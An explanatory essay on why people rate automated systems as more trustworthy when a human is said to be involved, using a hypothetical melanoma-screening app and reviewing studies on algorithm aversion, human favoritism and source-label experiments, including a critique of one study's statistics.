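# Why people trust an automated system more when a human is involved, before they have used it

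## Trust in a system before anyone has used it

People often rate an automated system as more trustworthy when they learn that a human makes, checks or controls its output, even if they have never seen the system work. In that case, they base their rating on a description, reputation, and what they already believe about machines and people, and it may not match what the human contributes.

Suppose two groups of people read about a phone app that examines a photo of a mole and reports whether it could be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Both groups read the same text, except that one group's version adds the sentence "A doctor reviews each result." Neither group has seen any results.

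Those five words give readers some reason to expect better results, because doctors know more about moles than most people do, and a company that pays one to look at results has presumably thought about mistakes. But readers don't know how often the app makes mistakes for the doctor to catch. They also don't know whether she sees the photo or only the app's verdict, how long she spends on it, or even whether she looks before the result reaches the patient. A doctor who overrules the app too readily could make the results worse. So readers can't tell how much improvement to expect.

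### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the research on trust in machines borrows its definition from a paper about trust between people at work, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Someone who accepts the mole app's "looks harmless" and stays at home is vulnerable in this sense, because they may lose months of treatment if the app is wrong.

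They argue that trust depends partly on three qualities that people see in the trusted party. Ability is competence in the specific matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person finds acceptable. Someone can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a kind mentor who doesn't understand the company can wreck a protégé's career.

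The scheme has to be adapted for an app, because an app has no intentions. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) points to the usual adaptation, by the automation researchers Lee and See, which uses the terms performance, purpose and process. When the description of the app includes a doctor, the original terms apply again, because a doctor can mean well or keep a promise.

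Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation under control, as when an employee works with a colleague he distrusts because a manager would punish any cheating. The doctor's review is roughly that kind of control, so a reader may accept reviewed results while still doubting the software. His higher rating then reflects trust in the app and doctor together, and a question about "the system" can't distinguish this from trust in the app alone.

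Perceived trustworthiness is how able, honest and well-meaning a person judges a system to be. Actual trustworthiness is how well the system performs and meets people's expectations. Since expectations differ, Schlicker and colleagues hold that one system's actual trustworthiness can differ from person to person. In an example with invented figures, two people both want a melanoma classifier to be right 90% of the time. It is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin, so it meets the standard for one of them but not for the other.

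Initial trust is the trust people form in a system before they use it. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust in fully automated driving system*, Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023) asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine that each of nine car brands sold a car that needed no human supervision on any road. Trust in the brand correlated with trust in the imaginary car at 0.65. The same people answered both sets of questions in one survey, so some of that correlation may reflect their general feeling about each brand. Still, they were able to rate their trust in cars that nobody could have tried and that had no driving record. Initial trust may also last. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work on an automatic weapons detector, in which operators who began with more trust also ended with more.

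Reliance means acting on a system's output, which is different from expressing trust in it. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates questionnaires from behavioural measures, such as how often people follow a system's recommendations or how much of a decision they hand over to it. Expressed trust and reliance usually rise and fall together, but not always. A patient may rate the reviewed app highly and still book an appointment because the stakes are high, and someone in a hurry may accept a result they doubt.

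### From a sentence to a rating

Schlicker and colleagues offer a general model of how one added sentence can lead to a higher rating. Their trustworthiness assessment model adapts psychological work on how people judge one another's character. People infer, for example, that someone who wears colourful clothes and talks a lot is an extravert. They can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly either, so they infer it from cues such as an accuracy figure, a company logo, a colleague's opinion or a sentence about a doctor.

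An accurate judgment then depends on four things, and the mole app can go wrong at each.

- Relevance: the cue has to go with how the system in fact performs. The doctor's review is a relevant cue if she catches errors, and much less of one if she approves whatever appears on her screen.
- Availability: people need access to the relevant cues. The company has announced the review, but it may never have published, or even counted, how many results the doctor changes and how many of those changes are right.
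- Detection: the reader has to notice the cue. A sentence in the product description is hard to miss. A table of error rates behind a faint link is easy to miss.
- Utilization: the reader has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. This is where five words can end up counting for more than a page of test results.

People tend to trust a system more when it has a humanlike appearance. That appearance can be irrelevant to what the system can do, because designers can give it to any system.

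Cui and colleagues use Lee and See's distinction between analytic and analogical information. Analytic information, such as a reliability figure, lets people reason about whether a system deserves trust. Analogical information, such as gossip or a brand's reputation, lets them sort the system into a familiar category with less effort. Without any numbers, about the most a reader can do with "A doctor reviews each result" is move the app from the category of phone gadgets to the category of medical care, even though the sentence looks analytic because it describes a procedure.

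A human's involvement also substitutes for an assessment that people can't make themselves. Schlicker and colleagues call evidence from someone else's assessment, such as a certification label, a "secondary cue", and they note that other researchers describe relying on such judgments as "trust by proxy". This is sensible up to a point, because most people couldn't understand a classifier's documentation. But it misleads them when the other person was careless or applied different standards. For example, a doctor may be checking only that no urgent case is missed, while the patient wants to know whether he can stop worrying.

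In the model, a person's judgment consists of what he thinks the system has, what he thinks it lacks, and what he can't tell. Someone who has read only a short description can't tell very much, so the extra sentence may raise his rating simply by telling him something he didn't know. The model is a conceptual framework that the paper doesn't test with an experiment. It helps locate an error but can't predict how large the error will be.

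Stitch Fix, a clothing service, selects clothes with a mix of algorithms and human judgment. Each shipment includes a personal note from a stylist, which *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes as a way of directing customers' attention to the human part of the selection.

### Four places where a human can stand

"Developed with doctors" and "reviewed by doctors" sound similar in an advertisement but describe different work. A human can have any of four roles in relation to an automated system.

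| Place | What the company might write about the mole app | What that person can do about one patient's result |
|---|---|---|
| Building or training the system | "Dermatologists labelled the photos it learned from" | Nothing, since their work ended before the patient took the photo |
| Writing the output | "A dermatologist writes your report" | Determine what it contains, mistakes included |
| Checking the output | "A doctor reviews each result" | Correct it, if she looks closely enough and early enough |
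| Making the final decision | "Your doctor decides what happens next" | Follow the app's result or set it aside |

Dermatologists who label training photos carefully may improve the result for every later patient, but they can't catch errors once the app is running. By contrast, the doctor who makes the final decision can treat her own patient well even if the app is worthless, but then the good outcome isn't due to the software. "Human in the loop" covers only some of the arrangements in the table, those in which a person must review, correct or approve the output before it takes effect. "A doctor reviews each result" doesn't necessarily mean this, since the doctor might review it afterwards.

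Li and colleagues describe an older scheme that grades how far a machine takes over each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The table instead classifies the human's share of the work.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is preferring human judgment even when an algorithm performs as well or better. In the first experiment in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people forecast how well business students had done, with a bonus for accuracy. Their forecasts were off by about 27 percentile points on average, and a statistical model's by about 22. Yet people who had seen 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true answers were less confident in it, and less willing to stake their bonus on it, than people who had not. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight because it comes from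 an algorithm. Logg and colleagues had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, attributed either to an algorithm or to other people. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to other people.

These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper had more confidence in the model than in themselves before they saw any forecasts, and their confidence in the model dropped with experience. Logg and colleagues complain, fairly, that other researchers cite the paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms.

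People may be less willing to trust a machine in medicine than in guessing weights. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), found that people tend to prefer AI only where they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. The summary gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often want a human doctor even when the AI is more accurate, because they feel that their circumstances are unique. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covered 440 effects and found an average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation, shrinking towards zero in the most recent years. The two reviews contradict each other on robots, with people warmer towards them in the first and coldest towards them in the second, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the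 finer details of either.

These comparisons are mostly between a human and an algorithm, whereas the mole app's extra sentence adds a human to an algorithm. A closer match is human favoritism, Zhang and Gosline's term for people's tendency to rate the same content higher when they know it came from a human expert, but not lower when they know it came from AI. This tendency may extend to systems people have never used.

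### When the added trust is a bias

A reader who trusts the app more because of the doctor has not made a mistake just by doing so. Human review can improve results, and then more trust is the right response. Human-involvement bias is the tendency to rate a system as more trustworthy because a human is said to take part, beyond what that human's part does for the output. The test therefore compares two differences:

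excess trust = (rise in expected correct results) − (rise in actual correct results)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the app alone gets 88 of 100 photos right. The doctor corrects 5 of the app's 12 errors but makes 2 of its correct results wrong, so 91 end up right, a gain of 3. Readers of the plain description expect 80 correct results, and readers of the longer one expect 92. That difference of 12 is 9 more than the actual gain from adding the doctor.

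The second group's estimate for the reviewed app is off by only one photo. Most of the error comes from the first group underestimating the app alone. The calculation detects whether people respond too strongly to the mention of a doctor, which is different from whether they overestimate the reviewed app. A study that measures only one of these can easily mislead people about the other. One misjudged app is also weak evidence of a bias, which has to appear as a pattern across systems and readers.

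Ordinary trust questionnaires don't suit this test, because a rise from 4.1 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale can't be converted into three more correct photos in a hundred. Researchers can instead ask how many results people expect to be right, or keep the output the same under both descriptions, as Logg and colleagues did with their 163-pound estimate. If the output is the same, the human has added nothing to it, so any rise in the accuracy people expect is excess.

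Some readers will want the doctor for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A court or medical board can hold a doctor accountable for a missed melanoma. Some people also feel that, as a matter of dignity, news of a possible cancer should come from a person. A reader who prefers the reviewed app for these reasons, but expects it to be exactly as accurate as the unreviewed one, has made no error about accuracy. Researchers who asked him only "how much do you trust this system?" would still count him as biased. He could, however, be wrong about accountability if the company's terms of service make nobody answerable for the review.

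## The reasons people give when choosing between systems they have never used

A trust rating doesn't show a person's reasons, so Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, collected about 3,000 written answers from more than 450 people in more than 30 countries. Each answer explained a choice between two fictional systems. One reason people gave was human involvement, and some of them counted on a human whom the description had never mentioned.

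### How the survey worked

Inie and three colleagues invented eight pairs of similar systems, such as two legal tools or two drones. They described each system in fewer than 80 words, roughly as a news article might, and gave no accuracy figures. In November and December 2023, people on Prolific, a website that pays study participants, read all eight pairs and had to choose one system from each. Some chose the system they would trust more for their own use, some chose the one they expected to give its users better output, and some answered both questions. They could then explain their choice in an optional text box. The team ran the survey in two rounds and reworded the descriptions for the second.

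Two papers draw on this survey, so neither independently confirms the other. *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) counts the choices, with 954 participants in all, and was presented at a conference in June 2024. Inie's own paper covers the written reasons. She posted it as a preprint in March 2024, and no peer-reviewed version seems to have followed.

All four researchers read at least 100 answers each and compared notes, and Inie then sorted the rest herself. She began with five lines of reasoning and ended with four, because one overlapped too much with the others. Another reader might well have grouped the answers differently.

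Many answers give no reason to trust the system. One woman chose a stock-picking app because she is a trader and could use it, which has no bearing on whether its tips would be good. Inie separates answers like hers from those that explain why a system would be more or less trustworthy, and the four lines of reasoning come from the second group.

### Any human, or a qualified human

Inie uses Zhang and Gosline's term "human favoritism" for one line of reasoning, the belief that a system can't perform as well as a human. People who reason this way trust a system more if any human makes or evaluates its output, and less if no human does. They also prefer systems that make suggestions to systems that act, because suggestions leave the final decision to a person.

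The human's part can be very small. One respondent trusted a restaurant app more than the stock-picking app and explained, "I trust human based recommendations better." The restaurant app's only human input is other diners' habits, which an algorithm turns into predictions.

Inie warns that people who reason like this may overestimate what humans can do. Another respondent saw no use for the stock-picking app because she knows how volatile the markets are and does her own research. The survey did not record her returns, so we can't check whether she is right.

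Inie's version is broader than the original, which doesn't involve rating AI lower. A belief that systems can't match humans is already a low opinion of systems, so it is closer to algorithm aversion. Inie holds that the core is a high regard for people, but adds that the answers often combined this with a dislike of the technology. Some answers may not concern performance, such as one that justice should be in the hands of people and not AI.

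Inie calls the second line of reasoning the black box rationale, the idea that people shouldn't trust what they can't question and explain. People who reason this way want the human involved to know the subject well enough to notice when the output is wrong.

The choice between two legal tools helps distinguish people who want any human involved from those who want a human able to check the output. Judy gives information to jurors, and JurisDecide gives it to lawyers. Humans decide what to do with the output of both, so someone who only wants a human involved has no reason to prefer either. A man from England chose JurisDecide because, he said, lawyers could check its facts, while a juror without legal training "wouldn't even know how to question the response".

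Inie and colleagues found that when people chose a system for their own use, they picked JurisDecide about half the time, in 166 of 315 choices in the first round and 153 of 305 in the second. If the lawyers' expertise had decided most people's choices, JurisDecide should have won easily, so other considerations may have cancelled out that expertise. One respondent, for example, thought that a jury could do with all the objective help it could get.

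For the mole app, readers who want any human involved should be satisfied with either "A doctor reviews each result" or "Our team reviews each result", but those who want a medical expert should be satisfied only with the first.

The qualified human can also be the user. A Canadian respondent trusted the restaurant app more than the stock-picking app only because he knows little about finance. Presumably he felt able to spot a bad restaurant recommendation but not a bad stock pick. By this reasoning, any system that teaches is hard to trust, because learners can't check answers in a subject they don't know yet. One woman chose a language tutor over a chatbot for academic topics for this reason. She thought the chatbot's sentences would read well and that a beginner would have trouble disbelieving them when they were wrong.

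Inie sees a danger in the black box rationale too. People who trust experts may also trust whatever systems the experts use, without knowing whether those systems correct the experts' mistakes or add to them.

### Reasons that don't depend on a human

The third line of reasoning is a general wariness of anything described as AI. Inie calls it OPSEC, short for "operations security", the practice of identifying what information needs protecting and who might threaten it. These respondents worried about surveillance, data leaks and apps designed to work against their users. Low stakes were about the only thing that reassured them, for example when the worst an app could do was recommend a bad restaurant. A human reviewer might not help much, because someone worried about who will see a photo of their skin may count the doctor as one more person who sees it.

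Wariness of this kind can depend on a single word. The team had written some descriptions in plainer terms, one of which called neural networks "weighted networks". One respondent preferred that system because it "doesn't use neural networks" and so would probably be more accurate. Another trusted an email assistant with his data more than he would trust "any AI", although the assistant was an AI system described without that term.

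The last reason is that many real problems are too messy for a computer. Inie calls this "wicked world, tame computers", alluding to the planning theorists Rittel and Webber, who called problems without a clear right answer "wicked". People who reason this way trust a system more if its task looks simple and its data look orderly, and many thought computers were safest with numbers. Some expected a machine to calculate better than humans, which is the opposite of human favoritism and resembles the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues measured.

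Respondents disagreed about which tasks are simple. One thought identifying a skin condition from a photo would be difficult, while another thought photos were more accurate than recorded speech. One thought people hardly disagree about what words mean, while another thought language was very hard because of accents and dialects. The descriptions didn't contain enough information to settle this, so respondents relied on their own ideas of how such systems work, and at least some of those ideas must be wrong.

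### The driver on the bus

The two vehicles were HaulIT, a freight truck, and Commuter, an overnight sleeper bus. Inie reports that many respondents chose the bus because they assumed it would still have a driver, although no description mentioned one. "There is both a person driving it and an AI in it," one person wrote.

People seem to have imagined a human and then trusted the system for having one, though the wording of the descriptions partly explains the result. The full descriptions, in the appendix to Inie and colleagues' paper, show that the word "driverless" moved from one vehicle to the other between the rounds. The table lists which vehicle was called "driverless" in each round and the share of people who chose the bus, calculated from the paper's counts.

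| | Words for the truck | Words for the bus | Chose the bus for their own use | Expected better output from the bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | "self-driving" or "driverless" | "a sleeper bus" | 139 of 314 (44%) | 146 of 314 (46%) |
| Second round | "neural networks-based" or "weighted networks-based" | "driverless" | 121 of 305 (40%) | 125 of 302 (41%) |

The person who wrote about the driver took part in the first round and compared a truck that the text called driverless or self-driving with a bus that it didn't. It was sensible to assume the bus had a driver, since almost every bus does and a company would be expected to mention it if its bus had none. This person had also seen the plainer description of the bus, which said it "has algorithms for avoiding other vehicles". That could describe the driver assistance in an ordinary new coach.

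So people may assume a human is involved simply because the familiar version of a service has one. Readers of the mole app's short description could assume that a doctor looks at the results, since that is how medical tests usually work. The company would then get some of the benefit of a doctor without paying for one or making a false statement. Such assumptions would also complicate experiments. If researchers compare a description that mentions a doctor with one that doesn't, and some readers of the second already assume there is one, the measured difference will be smaller than the effect of having a doctor rather than none.

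The imagined driver may not have mattered a great deal to the overall result. If it had, the bus should have lost many supporters once its description included the word "driverless". Its share fell by only about five percentage points on each question, and either drop could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the rest of the wording also changed and the two rounds had different participants. In both rounds most people chose the truck, and several explained that a truck carries no passengers who could die if it made a mistake.

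### From reasons to the size of an effect

None of the eight pairs offered the same system with and without a human. The truck and the bus differ in what they carry, and the legal tools differ in who uses them and why. Someone who chose the bus and mentioned its driver might have chosen it even without a driver. People also wrote their reasons after choosing, so a reason may justify a choice without having caused it.

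Because everyone had to choose, people could prefer one system while hardly trusting it. One woman wrote that she wouldn't trust either system and had picked the less offensive of the two.

Inie deliberately leaves out, for the most part, how many people gave each reason. She argues that people base their choices on more than they write down, that some express themselves better than others, and that a reason from a single respondent can still be worth knowing. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out which reasons exist, but it leaves open how common human favoritism is. Inie and colleagues give a hint in their list of the most frequent labels they attached to the answers, where human favoritism is eighteenth, far below usefulness, personal relevance and "random choice". The list appears to run from most to least frequent, though the paper doesn't say so.

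The sample also limits the result. Most participants came from South Africa and the UK, and most rated their own computer knowledge as average or better. Inie doesn't claim that the four lines of reasoning are the most common elsewhere.

Because none of her respondents had seen any output, she concludes that the human favoritism bias extends from judgments of content to judgments of whole systems. The answers show that people reason this way before they have used a system, but not that the reasoning is biased. An imaginary bus has no accident record with or without a driver, and someone who wanted a driver on an overnight bus in 2023 may have been right.

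### Human-like wording

Some respondents trusted a system because it seemed human, even though no person was involved. A man from Poland preferred the language tutor for this reason. If such impressions matter much, a company could raise trust by describing its software as though it were a person. Inie and colleagues designed their survey to test whether such descriptions have this effect.

They wrote two versions of each description. The human-like version used one of four kinds of language: words for thinking ("understands", "remembers"), words for independent action ("chooses"), biological metaphors ("brain", "neurons") or words for conversation ("tells you"). The plain version replaced those words, so "an intelligent stock broker" became "an automated stock broker". In every pair, each participant saw one randomly chosen system in its human-like version and the other in its plain version.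 If the wording made no difference, the human-like versions should have received about half the choices.

They received 2,544 of 4,985 choices when people chose for their own use, and 2,529 of 4,968 when people chose the system with better output. Both are 51%, not significantly different from half. With so many choices, an average effect of more than two or three percentage points would probably have shown up.

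The results varied somewhat between products. When people chose for their own use, they picked the human-like version about 56% of the time in each of two pairs, the restaurant and stock-picking apps and the two personal assistants. In the first round, Judy did worse when its description included a "brain" with "digital neurons", which was the version shown in 60 of the 149 times people chose Judy. Inie and colleagues suggest that such metaphors may strike people as contrived or uncanny, but they concede that this doesn't explain why JurisDecide did slightly better when it was described as having a "digital brain".

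Age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference for either wording, and the evidence for it is thin. The team tested five characteristics on two questions each, and one of the ten combined results fell just below the usual significance threshold (p = 0.048), which can easily happen by chance with ten tests. The most striking age group, people aged 61 to 65, made 120 choices for their own use, but these came from only 15 people, who each chose eight times.

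The versions also differed less than they could have. Inie and colleagues removed only one kind of human-like language from each plain version, so the plain finance app still "helps you plan".

The result is evidence against the idea that human-like words alone make people trust a system much more. It is less relevant to human involvement, because the wording changed only how the machine was described. Nobody checks the stock broker's tips before they reach the user, whether it is called "intelligent" or "automated".

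## Ratings of the same content when a human is named as its maker

Experiments with source labels can measure how much the mention of a human adds to a rating, which Inie's survey couldn't. A source label identifies whether a human, an AI or both produced something. Researchers show two groups the same text, change only the label and compare the ratings.

The term "human favoritism" comes from an experiment by Zhang and Gosline (2023), reported in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*. Their finding is narrower than the term suggests and probably less certain than they report.

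### Ten writers and ChatGPT-4

Ten professional writers from the consulting firm Accenture each wrote two texts of under 100 words. One advertised a product, such as an air fryer or an electric bike. The other supported a campaign, such as one to get people to wash their hands more often. Each writer did the first task alone. For the second, the writer received ChatGPT-4's text on the same subject and could edit it or take ideas from it.

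ChatGPT-4 also wrote a text on each of the ten subjects from a nearly identical prompt, and a second after Zhang and Gosline added the professional's text to the prompt. This gave them forty texts, four on each subject: one by a human alone, one by ChatGPT alone, one that a human finished with access to ChatGPT's text, and one that ChatGPT finished with access to a human's text.

Zhang and Gosline list the texts in an earlier version of the paper, *People's Perceptions (and Bias) Toward Creative Content generated by AI* (2023). For a travel mug, the professional wrote four short sentences, ending with "The Mug you won't drop." ChatGPT described the lid, the grip and the insulation, and ended with "Cheers to a greener future!"

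Then 1,203 people rated the texts online. Each person read ten texts, one on each subject, all made in the same way. Some people knew more than others about how the texts were made.

- The first group read nothing about humans or AI.
- The second group, the "partially informed" readers, learned about all four ways of producing the texts. The description presented the humans as experts from one of the world's best consulting firms and ChatGPT-4 as the state of the art. These readers didn't learn which of the four ways applied to their own texts.
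- The third group, the "informed" readers, got the same description, plus a line above each text naming how it had come about.

The four kinds of text and three levels of information made twelve combinations, with about 100 people in each. Participants imagined that they were selling the product or running the campaign. They rated their satisfaction with the text from 1 to 7 and named the most they would pay to use it, up to $1,000, though no real money was involved.

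### A gain for text by a human alone

Readers who knew nothing about the sources preferred ChatGPT's texts. The table lists their average satisfaction with each kind of text and how much the ratings differed among informed readers. Zhang and Gosline's p-values are the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed arising by chance if the label had no effect.

| Who produced the text | Satisfaction, source unknown | Change in satisfaction, source known | Change in log willingness to pay, source known |
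|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.93 | +0.09 (p = 0.003) | +0.18 (p < 0.001) |
| Human, with ChatGPT's text at hand | 4.95 | −0.004 (p = 0.91) | +0.10 (p = 0.23) |
| ChatGPT, with a human's text at hand | 5.23 | +0.08 (p = 0.12) | +0.12 (p = 0.10) |
| ChatGPT alone | 5.29 | −0.05 (p = 0.35) | −0.01 (p = 0.87) |

A gain of 0.09 is small, equivalent to nine readers in a hundred giving one point more. The gain in willingness to pay is easier to notice. Zhang and Gosline analysed the logarithm of each offer, which limits the influence of a few very large ones. The logarithm rose by 0.18, so the typical offer rose by about 20%, from about $100 to about $120. Informed readers also expressed more interest in the products (up 0.26 on a 7-point scale) and found the campaign texts slightly more convincing (up 0.10).

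The label narrowed ChatGPT's lead in satisfaction without eliminating it. Informed readers rated the human texts at about 5.02 and ChatGPT's at about 5.24.

Ratings rose significantly only for text written by a human alone. Some summaries of the study omit this detail. In their own research brief for MIT, *How Do People Regard AI-Created Content?* (2023), Zhang and Gosline write that "simply knowing a piece of content was generated by humans increases its perceived quality". An article from MIT Sloan also describes a positive bias toward content created by humans. Someone who reads only these summaries could conclude that a company can raise ratings by having a person go over the AI's draft, but satisfaction didn't change at all in that case (the table's second row).

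The study also does not rule out an effect of partial human involvement. Willingness to pay rose by about 11% for text that a human finished and by about 13% for text that ChatGPT finished from a human's work. Neither rise was significant, but neither is clearly different from the 20% rise for text by a human alone. Satisfaction rose by 0.08 for the texts that ChatGPT finished, almost exactly as much as for the texts by a human alone.

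The professionals also don't seem to have improved ChatGPT's drafts. Readers who didn't know the sources rated ChatGPT's own texts at 5.29 and the versions that humans finished at 4.95. A company that advertised this human contribution would be promoting a step that made its texts less satisfying to these readers.

In the earlier version of the paper, the headings of the two mixed-text columns seem to be swapped in the list of texts. The professional's recycling text opens by asking readers to imagine a choice that saved a single tree. The text under "Augmented Human", the name for text that a human finished, begins "Imagine making a simple decision today that could save a tree". That looks like ChatGPT's rewrite of the professional's text, which belongs under "Augmented AI". This needs checking, because the error is harmless only if it is confined to the list. If it was also in the survey,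 informed readers saw the wrong label on both kinds of mixed text.

The results suggest that the survey was correct. Zhang and Gosline report that human-finished texts did relatively well for products, where writers kept more of ChatGPT's wording. This is consistent with the texts under the other heading. Neither mixed label produced a significant gain in either case.

### The quality prime

The words "human expert" convey both that a human wrote the text and that the writer is good at it. The writer's implied skill might raise ratings by itself. Zhang and Gosline mention an experiment by Bar-Hillel and colleagues in which people thought more highly of a poem when they knew a famous poet had written it. In this effect, called a quality prime, readers who expect something good enjoy it more as they read, and so rate it higher.

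The partially informed readers knew that the texts came from top professionals, a state-of-the-art AI or the two together, so they had reason to expect competent work. They didn't know whether a human had written the text they were reading. If expecting competence is enough to raise ratings, they should have rated the human texts higher than readers who knew nothing did.

Readers' willingness to pay for the human texts was practically the same, and their satisfaction was lower, at 4.80 instead of 4.93. (The paper gives the drop as 0.013, presumably a misprint for 0.13.) Zhang and Gosline conclude that readers favor humans as such, and that a quality prime doesn't explain the gain.

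The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It counts against the idea that readers are satisfied with any competent author, but they may have been impressed specifically by a professional from a famous firm. Partially informed readers knew only that such a person might have written the text alone. In 2023, "ChatGPT-4" may not have suggested quality to everyone, so mentioning it could have cancelled out the effect of mentioning the experts. A better test would label the same text as written by either an expert or an ordinary person. If only the expert label raised ratings, readers would be responding to expertise, like Inie's respondents who wanted a human able to check the output.

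### How much of the gain could be chance

The gain in satisfaction is small (0.09), so its significance depends on how Zhang and Gosline calculated its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Dividing the gain by its test statistic of 2.96 gives a standard error of 0.03, which looks too small for groups of about 100 people.

Another comparison in the paper provides a check on this standard error. People rated ChatGPT's texts 0.36 higher than the human ones, with a test statistic of 5.65, so the standard error of that difference is 0.064. Both comparisons involve two groups of about 100 people who each rated ten texts, so their standard errors should be similar, but one is half the other.

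Even 0.064 is probably too small. It is the figure one gets by treating the roughly 1,000 ratings in each group as if 1,000 different people had given them. But each person gave ten, and someone who likes one advert may well be generous to the next. A group of 100 people with a few too many generous raters will have a high average on all ten texts. To allow for this, researchers "cluster" the ratings by person, which for ten ratings each makes the standard error roughly

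0.064 × √(1 + 9r)

where r is the correlation between ratings by the same person.

Zhang and Gosline don't mention clustering. They explain in a footnote that they adjusted for differences between the ten texts, partly to make the estimate more precise. This adjustment can reduce the standard error, but would halve it only if differences between the texts accounted for about three quarters of the variation in ratings, which is hard to believe for short texts by professionals.

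One possible explanation is that Zhang and Gosline clustered the ratings by text. This treats each text as a separate repetition of the experiment, so a label effect that is similar across all ten texts looks reliable. The same people rated all ten, however, so a group that happened to rate generously would raise all ten averages and make a chance difference look consistent. This is a guess, but they have published their data and code, so anyone can check it.

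The method did change for at least one other result. The earlier version and the published paper both estimate that human-finished texts were 0.44 points closer to ChatGPT-finished ones for products than for campaigns, but the p-value is 0.04 in the earlier version and 0.0003 in the published one.

The result for human favoritism depends heavily on the correlation r. The next table shows how many standard errors each result is from zero, using the standard errors implied by the paper's comparisons of ChatGPT's texts with human ones. A result usually needs to be about two standard errors from zero to count as significant.

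| | Every rating independent (r = 0) | Ratings by one person moderately related (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Human text gains 0.09 in satisfaction when readers know the source | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Human text gains 0.18 in log willingness to pay when readers know the source | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| ChatGPT's text leads human text by 0.36 in satisfaction, source unknown | 5.7 | 2.9 |

These figures are rough because they don't adjust for differences between texts. But they suggest that the preference for ChatGPT's writing is reliable, while the human favoritism could be due to chance.

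The partially informed readers' ratings are another reason for doubt. Their satisfaction was 0.13 lower than the first group's for human texts and 0.17 lower for ChatGPT's, but almost the same for both kinds of mixed text. A general description of the four methods seems unlikely to have that effect, but differences between the people in each group could easily explain it. Both gaps are larger than the 0.09 that Zhang and Gosline attribute to favoritism.

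### Liking humans or disliking AI

To distinguish human favoritism from AI aversion, researchers need ratings of the same text without a label. They can then see whether the human label raises ratings or the AI label lowers them. A study that compares only the two labels will find a gap in either case.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found a much larger effect than Zhang and Gosline. They took 200 Wikipedia introductions, 200 news summaries and 200 persuasive paragraphs, all written by humans. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small version of Llama 3.1 then rewrote the introductions to make them easier to read, and wrote their own summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chose between a human text and an AI text. Some saw no source labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.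 The table gives the share of workers who chose the text that a human had written.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, workers slightly preferred the AI texts, and for two of the three tasks, about half of their guesses about which text was human were wrong. Correct labels raised the preference for the human texts by 15 or 16 percentage points, while swapped labels lowered it by between 17 and 22 points. Workers moved toward whichever text was labeled as human, so who actually wrote it can't explain the shift.

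Zhu and colleagues call this a bias against AI, but their design can't distinguish that from a bias in favor of humans. Workers had to choose one of two texts, so avoiding the AI label and preferring the human one would produce the same result. Seeing both labels side by side may also have suggested to workers that the labels were supposed to matter. Some workers may have chosen by the label because it was quicker than reading both texts, since the persuasive ones were around 240 words each. The researchers excluded answers that took less than 20 seconds, but that is too little time to read two texts of that length. The typical worker took about four minutes, so skipping the reading probably explains only part of the effect.

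Evidence of aversion to AI-labelled content is clearer for news headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. People rated headlines with the label "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The first experiment included a baseline group that saw no labels.

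Zhang and Gosline found no such penalty in satisfaction or willingness to pay. They found one only in persuasiveness, where informed readers rated ChatGPT's campaign texts 0.19 points less convincing than uninformed readers did. The two studies may disagree because accuracy matters more in news than in an advert for a mug. Zhang and Gosline also introduced ChatGPT-4 as the state of the art, which is more favourable than the label "AI-generated" alone. Their study may also have missed a penalty. If its standard error for satisfaction should be about 0.12, its result for ChatGPT's texts is compatible with a drop of almost 0.3 points.

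### Later studies

These experiments tested models that newer ones have since replaced. Zhang and Gosline collected their ratings within months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, when many participants can't have had much experience with it. They found that readers preferred ChatGPT's adverts, but they tested only one model and ten writers. The effect of a label may also have changed, because it depends on what people think "AI" can do. That would fit the recent decline in aversion reported in *Not all AI is created equal*.

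Publications from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they knew about the source. The participants did not systematically favor human answers.

People still seem to judge creative writing more harshly if they believe an AI produced it. Berg, Raj and Seamans found this bias and reported that it was hard to overcome, according to Dolan (2026) in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, an article on the same research, notes that the penalty may persist, shrink or reverse as AI writing becomes more common.

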